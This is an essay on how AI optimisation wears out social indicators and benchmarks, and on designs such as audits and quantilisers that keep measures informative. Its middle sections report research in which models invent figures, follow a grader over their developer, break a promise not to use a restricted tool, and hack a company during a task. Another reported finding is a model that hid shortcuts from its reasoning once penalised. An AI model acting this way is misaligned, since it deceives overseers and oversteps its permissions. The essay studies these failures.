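*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used votes as the objective. Groups of four people received unequal sums of money and decided how much to put into a shared fund, which grew. A rule then divided the fund among them. The researchers trained an AI system on simulated players, modelled on earlier human players, to find a rule that would win a majority vote. New groups of real people then played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted for one.

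The AI's rule beat both equal shares and returning each player's own contribution with its growth. It rewarded players mainly for how much they gave relative to what they had, so a poor player who gave everything did well, while a rich player who gave little got almost nothing.

I think Koster's experiment differs from El and Zou's mainly in what the voters knew. Koster's players voted on rules after living under them for several rounds, with their own money at stake, so a rule that merely sounded fair would have had trouble winning. El and Zou's voters chose between descriptions of candidates and never found out how either would govern, which is closer to a real election campaign. But even informed votes have limits as an objective. Koster and colleagues warned that a system can win a majority by neglecting the minority.

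### How unrewarded traits spread

The models invented figures although nobody rewarded them for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe how an unrewarded trait can spread. Roughly, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to its covariance with reward. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait that correlated positively with reward became more common and one that correlated negatively became rarer, although the reward did not depend on either. A trait that never appeared could not spread.

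Suppose 10 per cent of a model's campaign statements contain an invented figure, and these win 1.2 times as often as the others because they contain more figures of every kind. If each round of training copies statements in proportion to their wins, 41 per cent will contain an invented figure after ten rounds. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims spread as the number of claims grew.

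*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related formula to predict which behaviours will spread in a real model. Each batch of training reinforces a behaviour in proportion to how common it already is, multiplied by its average advantage. With the same advantage, a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of attempts is reinforced a tenth as much as one that appears in 10 per cent. Developers could use this formula before the main training starts to look for unwanted behaviours that are likely to spread.

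Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI organisations, offers a general framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks. For example, working out what the grader rewards helps with both winning votes and writing software, while a trick for winning votes doesn't help with software.

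### Measuring whether a model pursues the score

A model that works out what its grader rewards can be hard to tell from one that does what its developers want, because both score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tell them apart by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and the developer dislikes it, and the other learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies behave that way. A large gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the developer's.

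They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the results:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
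|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looks very honest in one column and very dishonest in the other, and the columns differ only in what it learned about the grader from the documents. Before it had seen any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the dishonest column. The gap also grew for harmless choices of coding style, but the models' responses to other authorities, such as users or a fictional EU law, changed little.

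This may not happen in every model. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and couldn't. It was a course project, so it's weak evidence against the original finding, but it suggests that the amount or type of training matters.

Adding a rule to an AI system that optimises social indicators may change its behaviour less than it seems to. If a council's AI agent pursues whatever its grader rewards, an instruction to stay honest will work only where the agent expects someone to grade honesty.

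### Acemoglu's case for narrower tasks

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI companies keep retraining the same large models to score well on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and task completion. He suspects that each round of retraining distorts the model's general behaviour, often unpredictably. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a task, and one reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it". He recommends confining models to clearly defined fields, such as legal work, and using simpler metrics that are harder to game.

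The research on training gives his first recommendation some support. If varied training favours reward-seeking, a model trained for one field should be less likely to develop it. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model in which sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very rare to begin with.

But a narrow task doesn't prevent gaming. El and Zou trained each model on a single task, and their campaign models still became more populist. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four small games with built-in loopholes, one of them a flawed proxy metric, and the models often learned to exploit them. Narrow training probably makes bad behaviour less likely to spread from campaigning to, say, accounting, but it wouldn't help the voters who read the campaign statements.

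I'm more doubtful about simpler metrics. Vote share and opinion change are both very simple, and training on vote share made models more populist, while training on opinion change made them less accurate. The AI Economist's score was more complicated than total income, and better for it, because total income alone would not have rewarded the planner for increasing equality. In the over-optimisation experiments, the larger and more complex reward models held up longer.

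Acemoglu also asks for metrics that are harder to game, which seems to me the important part. A simple metric can be hard to game if it records the outcome people want, as a death register does for emergency care. The votes in Koster's experiment came close to this, because players had already seen what each rule did for them. Campaign votes are cast before voters see the effects of their choice, so making them simpler to count wouldn't make them harder to game.

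## How fast AI exploits a measure, and how fast institutions revise it

A measure that people can game may still be useful if somebody revises it often enough. When teachers learn which topics a test covers and teach mainly those, examiners can change the topics, and for a while the scores again reflect how well students know the subject. The worry is that AI will speed up the gaming more than the revision.

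### A simple model

Suppose an indicator matches its goal after each repair, and the gap between them then grows by r points a year. If an institution repairs the indicator every T years, the gap reaches rT just before each repair and averages rT/2. If the gap grows by one point a year and repairs happen every ten years, the average gap is 5 points. If AI makes exploitation ten times as fast and the schedule stays the same, the average gap is 50 points. Reducing it to 5 again would take a repair every year.

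In practice the gap usually has a ceiling, because scores have a maximum and loopholes run out. If the gap can't exceed 40 points, the faster exploitation reaches that limit after four years, and the indicator stays at its most misleading for the remaining six. The ten-year average is then 32 points instead of 50, which is still more than six times the original gap.

Repairs are also rarely perfect. If each one leaves a gap of g, the average becomes g + rT/2.

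### Car tests and national accounts

European car emissions fit this model well. The EU limits cars' carbon dioxide emissions by setting targets for their results in an official test (International Council on Clean Transportation, 2024), so carmakers have a reason to do well in the test whether or not their cars do well on the road. The EU had used the same laboratory test since the early 1990s. According to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, by the mid-2010s new cars burned 42 per cent more fuel on the road than in the test, and this gap had more than quadrupled since 2001.

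The EU introduced a new emissions test in 2017, after the diesel scandal. The gap between official and on-road emissions grew from 8 per cent in 2018 to 14.1 per cent in 2022 (Clean Energy Wire, 2024). Official emissions fell by 7.3 per cent over the same period, while on-road emissions fell by 2.3 per cent, so about two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road. This is decoupling, but not a Goodhart failure, because real emissions did fall a little.

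In the model, the repair left a gap of about 8 percentage points, which then grew by about 1.5 points a year. If that continued for 25 years, roughly the lifetime of the old test, the gap would reach about 46 points, close to the old test's final gap.

This comparison is rough, because the figures come from German drivers who record their fuel use online and may not be typical. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry devices that monitor fuel use, and the European Commission now collects the data. For cars registered that year, the devices showed larger gaps of 23.7 per cent for petrol and 18.1 per cent for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The new test also does much worse on plug-in hybrids, whose official emissions depend on an assumption about how often people drive on electricity. The ICCT estimated that their gap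 was about 400 per cent in 2023, according to EVMagz.

Revising the rules for calculating GDP takes even longer. Editions of these rules, the System of National Accounts, came out in 1953, 1968, 1993 and 2008, according to slides presented by Singh (2025). In 2020, the UN's statistical commission asked for a plan for the next revision, and the UN endorsed the new edition in June 2025 (UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025)). Countries are supposed to start using it in 2029 or 2030, but those dates are "only guidelines", according to minutes published by the UN Statistics Division. If countries meet them, the process will have taken nine or ten years from the request to the first use.

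These revisions mostly respond to changes in the economy, such as digitalisation, rather than to gaming. Chinese counties reported growth that hadn't happened under the old definition of GDP, and a new definition wouldn't have stopped them. But the dates show how long it takes to change a number that most of the world has agreed to calculate the same way.

### How quickly AI wears out a test

The best-dated evidence on the other side of this comparison comes from *benchmarks*, sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI models. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove bad ones. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other companies to do the same.

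OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. If all the other problems in the benchmark were sound, a model that solved only those would score about 84 per cent. The best score was already 80.9 per cent, which left little room to measure further improvement.

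The other reason is that every leading model OpenAI checked could recall details of some problems or their official solutions. The problems came from public code, which AI developers use for training, so this could happen without anyone intending to cheat. Scores rose partly because the answers were already in the training data, and OpenAI concluded that further gains no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work.

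FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of the problems by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. Models had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026, which left the test little room to measure further progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Forecasters had done better in an earlier survey, whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*).

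A FrontierMath score of 94 per cent is too high to distinguish between the best models, but it may still be accurate. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems and had thirty experts grade the answers. The best system solved nine. Todd notes that AI had by then solved hundreds of open problems, which it could not have done by remembering the answers.

Epoch AI also withheld some FrontierMath solutions from OpenAI, which funded the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model solved 52 per cent of the main problems whose solutions the company had, and 42 per cent of the rest. Among the hardest problems, it solved 25 per cent of those OpenAI had seen and 55 per cent of those it hadn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. The samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage from seeing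 the material, but such an advantage can't account for most of the rise in scores.

So high scores on a worn-out test may reflect real ability, whereas a decoupled test has stopped tracking the goal. FrontierMath is mostly worn out, while SWE-bench Verified was both worn out and decoupled. Social indicators can wear out too. Little and Meng's index of whether voters have a choice of parties now averages about 0.95, so it does little to distinguish most countries, though there is no sign that anyone has gamed it. The remedy for a worn-out test is a harder one. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI announced a test of 68 unsolved problems, on which the best model scored 3 per cent (Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*).

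Some tests become too easy even faster. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, came out in March 2026, and about six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on it using software OpenAI had built to run the model. The programmer Willison points out that the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software. Whether the test has become too easy therefore depends on which result one accepts.

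AI probably exploits benchmarks at close to its top speed, because developers badly want to do well on them and a model can attempt every task again each night. But the cost of trying is falling for every measure. Research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* found that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a search for loopholes that costs $1 million when a regulator designs a measure would cost about $6,000 two years later, which is sooner than most regulators review their measures.

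### AI as a help in revision

AI can look for faults in a measure as well as exploit them. When mathematicians gave a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second review, they found errors in about 1 in 20 (Epoch AI). In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human experts checked the flags, and on 12 June, a month after announcing the review, Epoch AI released a new version. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the total (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

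Part of the rise from 40 to 94 per cent probably came from correcting the test, because a model that solves a problem correctly scores nothing for it if the answer key is wrong.

Most social indicators would take longer to repair than AI benchmarks. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, so it didn't need dozens of governments to agree to the changes, and mathematicians can agree on whether an answer is right. OpenAI used a model to find out what other models had memorised from SWE-bench Verified, but needed several large rounds of human review to find the faulty tests. People would also disagree about what counts as a fault in a democracy index.

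Suppose a revision takes ten years, with three spent on research and drafting and seven on negotiation and implementation. If AI did the research and drafting instantly, the revision would still take seven years. If AI also made exploitation ten times as fast, the average gap would be seven times what it was before, assuming the gap has no upper limit. AI could help with the negotiation too, but governments that benefit from the old measure would have no more reason than before to agree to a new one.

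### A conference that changed its rules in advance

STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, introduced new policies to try to repair its submission system before the damage was done. A submission used to be fairly good evidence that its authors understood the problem, because it was so hard to write a plausible paper without understanding it. STOC explains in a statement on the policies that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without that understanding.

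For its 2027 conference, STOC limited each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors must also record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. They can use AI to prepare it, but one of them must appear on screen and give the talk, and reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone (STOC). The video tests the authors' understanding more directly than the paper does.

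The conference had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without the new rules. The public list shows 1,665.

That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 members of the programme committee, compared with 8 at the old volume. The limit of five was unlikely to hold the total down by itself, since 333 people working alone could have submitted as many papers without exceeding it. Submissions grew by more than at SODA and ITCS, two similar conferences earlier in the year, where they rose by 50 and 66 per cent. But AI use spread quickly in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August.

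The count does not show that the rules failed. Without them, submissions might have tripled to about 2,400, as they did in a year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Some of the extra papers may be excellent, given what AI can now prove. The final number may also be lower, because STOC treats any paper without a video as withdrawn. A better test of the rules would be whether authors can answer questions about their accepted papers in June. So far, STOC's experience shows that an institution can revise its rules within a year and still have twice as many papers to read.

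### Slow events and broken records

AI can't speed up everything that an indicator depends on. A city holds an election only every few years, however many messages its AI system writes, and a carmaker needs years to develop an engine. AI can't make exploiting these measures ten times as fast if each attempt has to wait for a physical or legal event. This is probably the best reason to doubt that benchmarks are a good guide to what will happen to social indicators.

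But there are often quicker ways to reach the same number. A campaign can test its messages on simulated voters between elections, and El and Zou's simulated customers predicted real readers' preferences quite well. A slow event protects an indicator only if people record it faithfully, and records can be changed much faster than the events they describe, as the English ambulance trusts showed. Volkswagen passed laboratory tests of its diesel cars without building a cleaner engine, using software that detected when a test was taking place.

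Frequent revisions make an indicator's results harder to compare over time. Statisticians can link an old version to a new one by running both for a while, but each link adds some error. Suppose the typical error is one point and the errors are independent. Over 16 years, revising every four years would add a total error of about 2 points, and revising every year would add about 4. If the goal had really improved by a quarter of a point a year, the total improvement would also be 4 points, and the error from yearly revisions could easily hide it.

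AI researchers can partly avoid this problem by running an old model on a new test, but nobody can go back and ask the voters of 2005 a better survey question. This is a good reason not to revise a trust survey every year as a precaution, particularly if nobody is rewarded for its results.

### When exploitation wins

As a rough test based on the model, if the gap grows by r points a year and people can accept an average gap of 5 points on top of whatever each repair leaves behind, they need to repair the measure at least every 10/r years. The gap for European cars grew by 1.5 points a year, which would require a repair every six or seven years. A determined regulator could manage that. At 15 points a year, the measure would need a repair every eight months. A conference or a software company might keep up with that, but the statisticians who compile the national accounts could not.

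Exploitation is likely to grow fastest where an AI system gets the updated measure soon after each attempt, attempts take little effort, and others can copy what works. Counts of public comments meet all three conditions, so a single campaign could flood a regulator with comments.

Repairing a measure takes longest when it needs the consent of people who benefit from the current figure. China's repeated campaigns against false statistics ran into this problem because the cities that had to correct the figures also reported them. Knowing about a problem doesn't ensure a quick repair either. Drivers' fuel records show the gap between official and actual fuel use in Europe widening from 2001 onwards, but the old test stayed in use until 2017. If nobody collects separate evidence, the measure may never be repaired, and the gap between the measure and what it is meant to track can reach its maximum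 even if exploitation is slow.

The council's turnout target falls in between. Its AI system gets only one official result every few years, but it can learn every day from how residents respond to its messages. The council has the years between elections to change what it rewards, provided it finds out how the system gained the last nine points of turnout.

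## Designs for keeping an indicator informative, and how they have fared

Besides revising a measure after people have learned to exploit it, designers can try to make exploitation harder from the start. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes four ways to do this: keeping the measure secret, leaving part of it to chance, using several measures, and choosing the measure after people have acted. Manheim argues mostly from examples, so evidence that these designs work has to come from elsewhere.

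### Secrecy, chance, variety and hindsight

An exam is a familiar example of a secret measure. Pupils know the subject but not the questions, so their best preparation is to learn the subject. Manheim thinks secrecy suits cases like this, where people understand the goal without knowing how anyone will measure it. Secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded and work out why, so it's best to use a secret measure once and then replace it. This would happen especially fast in training an AI system, because every reward reveals something about the score. A system that tries thousands of messages and learns which ones score well will act as if it had been given the formula.

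Suppose the council in the opening example has four measures of a good election and picks one at random after the election to set the vendor's fee. The vendor can no longer safely concentrate on turnout. But a system that maximises its average reward would treat this lottery the same as a contract that pays a quarter of the fee for each measure. For such a system, the benefit comes from including all four measures, and the lottery only saves the council the cost of measuring the other three. A cautious human contractor might respond more strongly, for fear of a bad draw. Manheim warns that people tend to find random rewards unfair, and that random weights follow the goal less closely than carefully chosen ones.

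Using several measures helps because people neglect whatever nobody counts. Even a crude record of time spent on art would make it harder for a school to drop art altogether. However, each new measure needs its own defences, and more measures don't help if one trick defeats them all. Pupils who can copy answers in mathematics can copy them in history too. Adding measures also helps less when their unintentional errors are correlated. Averaging four equally noisy measures halves the typical error if the errors are independent, but reduces it by only about a fifth if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Laboratory experiments that combined reward models ran into this limit.

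Choosing the measure afterwards lets a judge discount whatever people gamed. The council could read the vendor's messages after the election and refuse to pay for votes won by threats. But this gives the judge discretion, which invites favouritism, and it delays feedback, so people learn less from it. Manheim suggests publishing a list of possible measures in advance and letting an uninvolved third party drop the compromised ones. People then have less reason to game a measure, because it may be dropped.

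Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people would exploit a measure before they adopt it. AI should make this much easier. The council could ask an agent to list fifty ways to raise turnout, without letting it carry any of them out, and read the list before signing a contract.

### Random audits

Random audits have better experimental support than any of these. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Villages normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a central government audit. Before construction began, some villages, chosen at random, were told that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

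Olken estimated how much money went missing by sending engineers to dig samples from the finished roads, price the materials and ask villagers what wages they had received. The difference between the engineers' estimate of the cost and the village's accounts was 27.7 per cent in villages without the promised audit and 19.2 per cent in those with it. The size of the effect is uncertain. If audits did nothing, a difference of at least 8.5 points between the two groups would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time, and one of Olken's alternative analyses put the reduction at only 4.8 points.

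Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when villages were certain to be audited. Auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, which seldom prove theft. The audits seem to have worked best where the results could hurt the village head. Olken estimates that only about 6 per cent of the money went missing in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

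Audits also moved some of the corruption elsewhere. The auditors did not check who was hired for the project, and in audited villages the project head's relatives became 14 percentage points more likely to get a job on it. The average household's chance was 30 per cent. Even without audits, villages cheated where it was hardest to check. They reported prices honestly, since anyone can ask a supplier what sand costs, but exaggerated how much sand they had used.

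Brazil has run audits by lottery on a much larger scale, auditing 1,949 municipalities by February 2015, some more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found about 8 per cent less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those audited for the first time. The government chooses municipalities by public lottery, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. A past audit also raised the chance of later legal action by 20 per cent.

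According to Avis and colleagues, corruption fell mostly because mayors feared legal and other consequences besides losing elections. News of an audit also reduced corruption in neighbouring municipalities that had local media. The audits did not reduce mismanagement. In Puerto Rico, where the government released some audit reports just before elections, corruption fell in the short term but returned in later rounds of audits. Avis and colleagues stress that Brazilian mayors, by contrast, could not anticipate their audits.

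Audits can also penalise people for giving auditors more to check. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, studied Chilean public purchasing, where officials can hold an auction or give a contract directly to a supplier. Auctions follow more rules, so auditors made more than twice as many checks on them as on comparable direct contracts, and found twice as many infractions. After audits, officials held fewer auctions and suppliers faced less competition. AI audits could have a similar effect, because a vendor whose system keeps full logs gives an auditor far more to criticise than one whose system keeps almost none. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the same logs from every vendor and judging vendors on the share of checks they fail instead of the number of faults.

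Sampling suits AI in one respect, because the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the amount of activity. If 1 per cent of a campaign's messages contain a threat, an auditor who reads 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the system sent a hundred thousand or a hundred million. But sampling often misses rare abuses. If one message in a thousand contains a threat, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

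### Measures that nobody has a reason to raise

Held-out measures, such as the federal test in Kentucky and the surveys in the feed experiments, stay useful only while nobody gains from raising them, and a change in policy could give people a reason to raise them.

Manheim gives the British example of a phonics check that experts developed to identify young schoolchildren at risk of struggling with reading. It soon became a way of grading teachers and schools.

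One way to protect an indicator is to collect too little data to score anybody. A survey of 2,000 people can track a country's trust in its tax offices, but if there are 200 offices, it reaches only about ten people per office, too few to rank them. The drawback, as with the British crime survey, is that it also can't show which office has a problem. A government can still use the small survey as a general check, and send auditors to a few places when the survey result differs from the official figures.

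### Keeping a diagnostic out of training

For AI systems, the equivalent protection is never to train on the measure used to check them. Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and overseers can read it for signs of a shortcut, such as code that passes a test without doing the job. If developers penalise a model for writing about shortcuts, it can avoid the penalty by taking them without mentioning them.

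*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's accompanying safety report. During the training run, words about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

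If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone who relied on the wording would have seen an improvement while the number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

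A developer can break the rule without adding the diagnostic to the reward. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a campaign chatbot, all equally pushy, and keeps the one that does best in a survey of whether voters felt pressured. If the survey's typical error is 2 points, the winning version will look nearly 4 points better than it is. Retraining the chatbot until its survey result is good has much the same effect, and may produce a chatbot that pressures voters without their noticing. To check the final version reliably, the company has to repeat the survey with new people.

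A developer who can't train on a diagnostic can still respond to a bad result. If a model's reasoning shows that it is exploiting a faulty test, the developer can fix the test and see whether the reasoning changes by itself.

### Independent statistical offices

China's survey teams and automated monitors reduced falsification by removing local officials' control over the figures. They worked because the central government wanted accurate figures about its counties. A figure used to judge the head of the government is harder to protect.

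On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a weak jobs report, with large downward revisions to earlier months. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the numbers "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. Mutikani (2026) notes in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that the president offered no evidence.

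The statistician Kaiser Fung argues in *Story-first governing* (2025) that, after the commissioner's dismissal, the next head of the bureau would have to publish figures that pleased the administration or risk being dismissed too. No law tied the commissioner's job to the employment figures, but the dismissal created a penalty for publishing unwelcome ones.

A year later, on 7 August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto as McEntarfer's successor. Mutikani reports that Matsumoto is a career economist who joined the bureau in 2015 and was on leave to work for the White House's economic advisers when Trump chose him. The vote was 51 to 47, but it covered dozens of nominees at once, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of Matsumoto.

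A professional from inside the bureau is a reassuring choice, and none of this shows that anyone has altered a figure. The bureau checks its monthly job estimates once a year against unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all American jobs, so a false total would be hard to keep up for long. Staff who remember the dismissal might still delay an unwelcome revision or choose the more flattering of two reasonable methods, and the tax records might not expose either.

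A law can give a commissioner a fixed term, but how much this protects the commissioner depends on whether a president can end the term early. The best safeguard may be for several bodies that answer to different authorities to produce overlapping figures, so that no single dismissal affects them all.

### Floors and alarms

Many of the failures in formal models come from pushing a measure as high as it will go. A floor instead sets a minimum level and gives no reward for exceeding it. Manheim's example is a bonus for reaching a set sales figure, which gives salespeople less reason to harass customers than an unlimited commission does. Once a town has reached a turnout floor of 50 per cent, its AI system gains nothing from a cleverer and riskier campaign.

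Towns below the floor are under as much pressure as before, so a town at 49 per cent has a strong reason to cheat. People also treat limits as targets. When regulators capped the working hours of airline crews and required airlines to record them, the airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. Manheim thinks crews may have ended up more overworked than before. Floors can also make people complacent, since nobody gains by doing better than the minimum.

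An alarm is a level of an indicator that prompts an investigation. It needs less accuracy than a target, because it doesn't have to show what is wrong. Manheim compares such measures to a strange noise from a car engine, which is a good reason to open the bonnet even though it is a poor guide to the fault. But alarms soon become useless if there are too many. If a city follows 20 indicators, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any year, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one, and its staff may learn to ignore the alarms.

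### Quantilisers

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more formal way to limit optimisation, called a *quantiliser*. It ranks a range of ordinary options by the proxy and picks at random from, say, the best tenth instead of choosing the top one.

Picking at random from the top-scoring options caps the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose one in 10,000 of the campaign plans a council's staff might write would be disastrous. Even if every disastrous plan scores in the top tenth, a random pick from that tenth has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being disastrous. A system that always takes the highest-scoring plan would choose a disastrous one whenever it came top. Picking from the top hundredth should give a better score, but it raises the limit on the risk to one in 100.

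The simple model from earlier shows what this insurance costs a council that chooses among 10,000 programmes.

| Errors in the measure | True value of the top-scoring programme | True value of a random pick from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The quantiliser loses more than half of the benefit when the errors are well behaved, but does about four times as well when they aren't. A council that doesn't know which case applies might reasonably prefer the quantiliser's steadier result.

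The guarantee depends on disastrous plans being rare among the ordinary options. If an AI system writes the 10,000 plans, disastrous ones may be much more common than among plans written by staff. The risk also adds up over repeated use: 1,000 choices with a one in 1,000 risk each give a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. A vendor paid by results would also rather maximise, because its rivals will. Nobody seems to have tested quantilisers in the field on a social indicator, so the case for them remains theoretical.

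### Judgement by inquiry

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) make a more ambitious proposal in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*. They argue that AI oversight should examine its own measures instead of relying on fixed ones. If a platform optimises engagement, for example, its engineers, outside researchers and affected users would meet periodically to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure.

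Their practical suggestions include keeping measures separate, because a single combined score hides cases where one quality improves at another's expense. They also suggest evaluators with different incentives, independent reviews of whether each measure still tracks its goal, and sunset clauses, under which a measure expires unless somebody shows that it still works. The warning signs they list include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top systems that all score nearly the same, and gains that don't appear in real use.

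The Hubble Space Telescope shows the need for an independent check. Its faulty mirror passed its tests before launch in 1990 because the test instruments were badly calibrated and NASA used no effective independent cross-check. The telescope's first images were blurred.

Gasser and colleagues go too far when they assume that every measure will decay under enough pressure. Some proxies in formal models stay useful however strongly people optimise them, and the four-hour emergency target saved lives despite plenty of gaming. A sunset clause would therefore sometimes remove a measure that still worked, although a review would usually keep it. Gasser and colleagues concede that today's AI governance institutions can't yet carry out the remedy they propose.

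Olken's experiment also tested something close to their idea of involving the people affected. In some villages, officials handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the road builders explained their spending, and attendance rose by about 40 per cent. In others, villagers also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measurably reduced the total amount of missing spending. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because villagers knew what they had earned and wanted to be paid in full, but they had no effect on missing materials. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them without the village government's involvement.

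An inquiry that includes the public is therefore likely to work best on harms that people can see and have a personal reason to report. For example, voters could tell a panel that a message had frightened them, but would struggle to report that an AI system had quietly left their neighbourhood out of a turnout campaign.

### Acting on an indicator without making it a target

All of these designs face a dilemma. An indicator that nobody acts on is a waste of money, but once people expect action, they have a reason to influence the indicator. The three common responses each help only under certain conditions.

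One design is to act on the indicator only rarely. This relieves the pressure on it only if the penalties aren't raised to compensate. An office that loses £1 million in every bad year has the same average loss as one that loses £10 million in a tenth of its bad years, chosen at random, and the second arrangement may frighten a cautious manager more. Acting rarely also leaves real problems unaddressed for longer.

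Another design is to use the indicator to find and fix the causes of problems, instead of attaching rewards or penalties to its level. Manheim suggests that an organisation could use its performance figures to find who is doing well and ask them to help those who are falling behind, without paying anyone a bonus. If a survey showed that trust in a housing office had fallen, the city could audit the office's decisions and correct any mistakes, without cutting anyone's pay over the result.

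Officials may still dread an audit and try to avoid triggering one. Suppose an office has a 10 per cent chance of an audit in a normal year and a 50 per cent chance after trust falls. Hiding the fall then reduces its risk by 40 percentage points. If the city audited 40 per cent of offices at random every year, and the chance after a fall stayed at 50 per cent, hiding the fall would reduce the risk by only 10 points. Auditing more offices at random therefore weakens the incentive to manipulate the indicator, and also finds problems that the indicator misses. The city could also investigate unexplained rises, so that a nine-point jump in turnout would attract as much attention as a nine-point fall. This would make it risky to improve the indicator artificially.

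The third design separates the people who measure from the people whose performance they measure. This worked in Chinese counties, and Brazil's federal auditors have some of the same protection because they are well paid, win their posts through competitive exams and work in teams. The American dismissal shows that measurers can still come under pressure from whoever appoints them, if that person's reputation depends on the figure. Separation also needs an outsider with a reason to complain, such as an opposition party, a newspaper or a court.

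Together, these replies reduce the pressure but don't remove it. The remaining pressure depends on what people lose when the figure moves, so the council can control it better by lowering those stakes than by finding a cleverer measure.

### Turnout, trust and human review

The designs with the most support are random audits, separate measures kept out of every reward, and inquiries that don't depend only on bad results. They would look different for each indicator.

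| Indicator | What to check at random | What to keep out of rewards and training | What should start an inquiry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter turnout | Messages sent to voters, and which residents received none | A survey of why people voted and whether they felt pressured | A large unexplained change in either direction | People may not notice or admit pressure |
| Trust in an agency | A sample of the agency's decisions | The trust survey itself | Trust and the quality of decisions moving apart | Honesty is harder to audit than accuracy |
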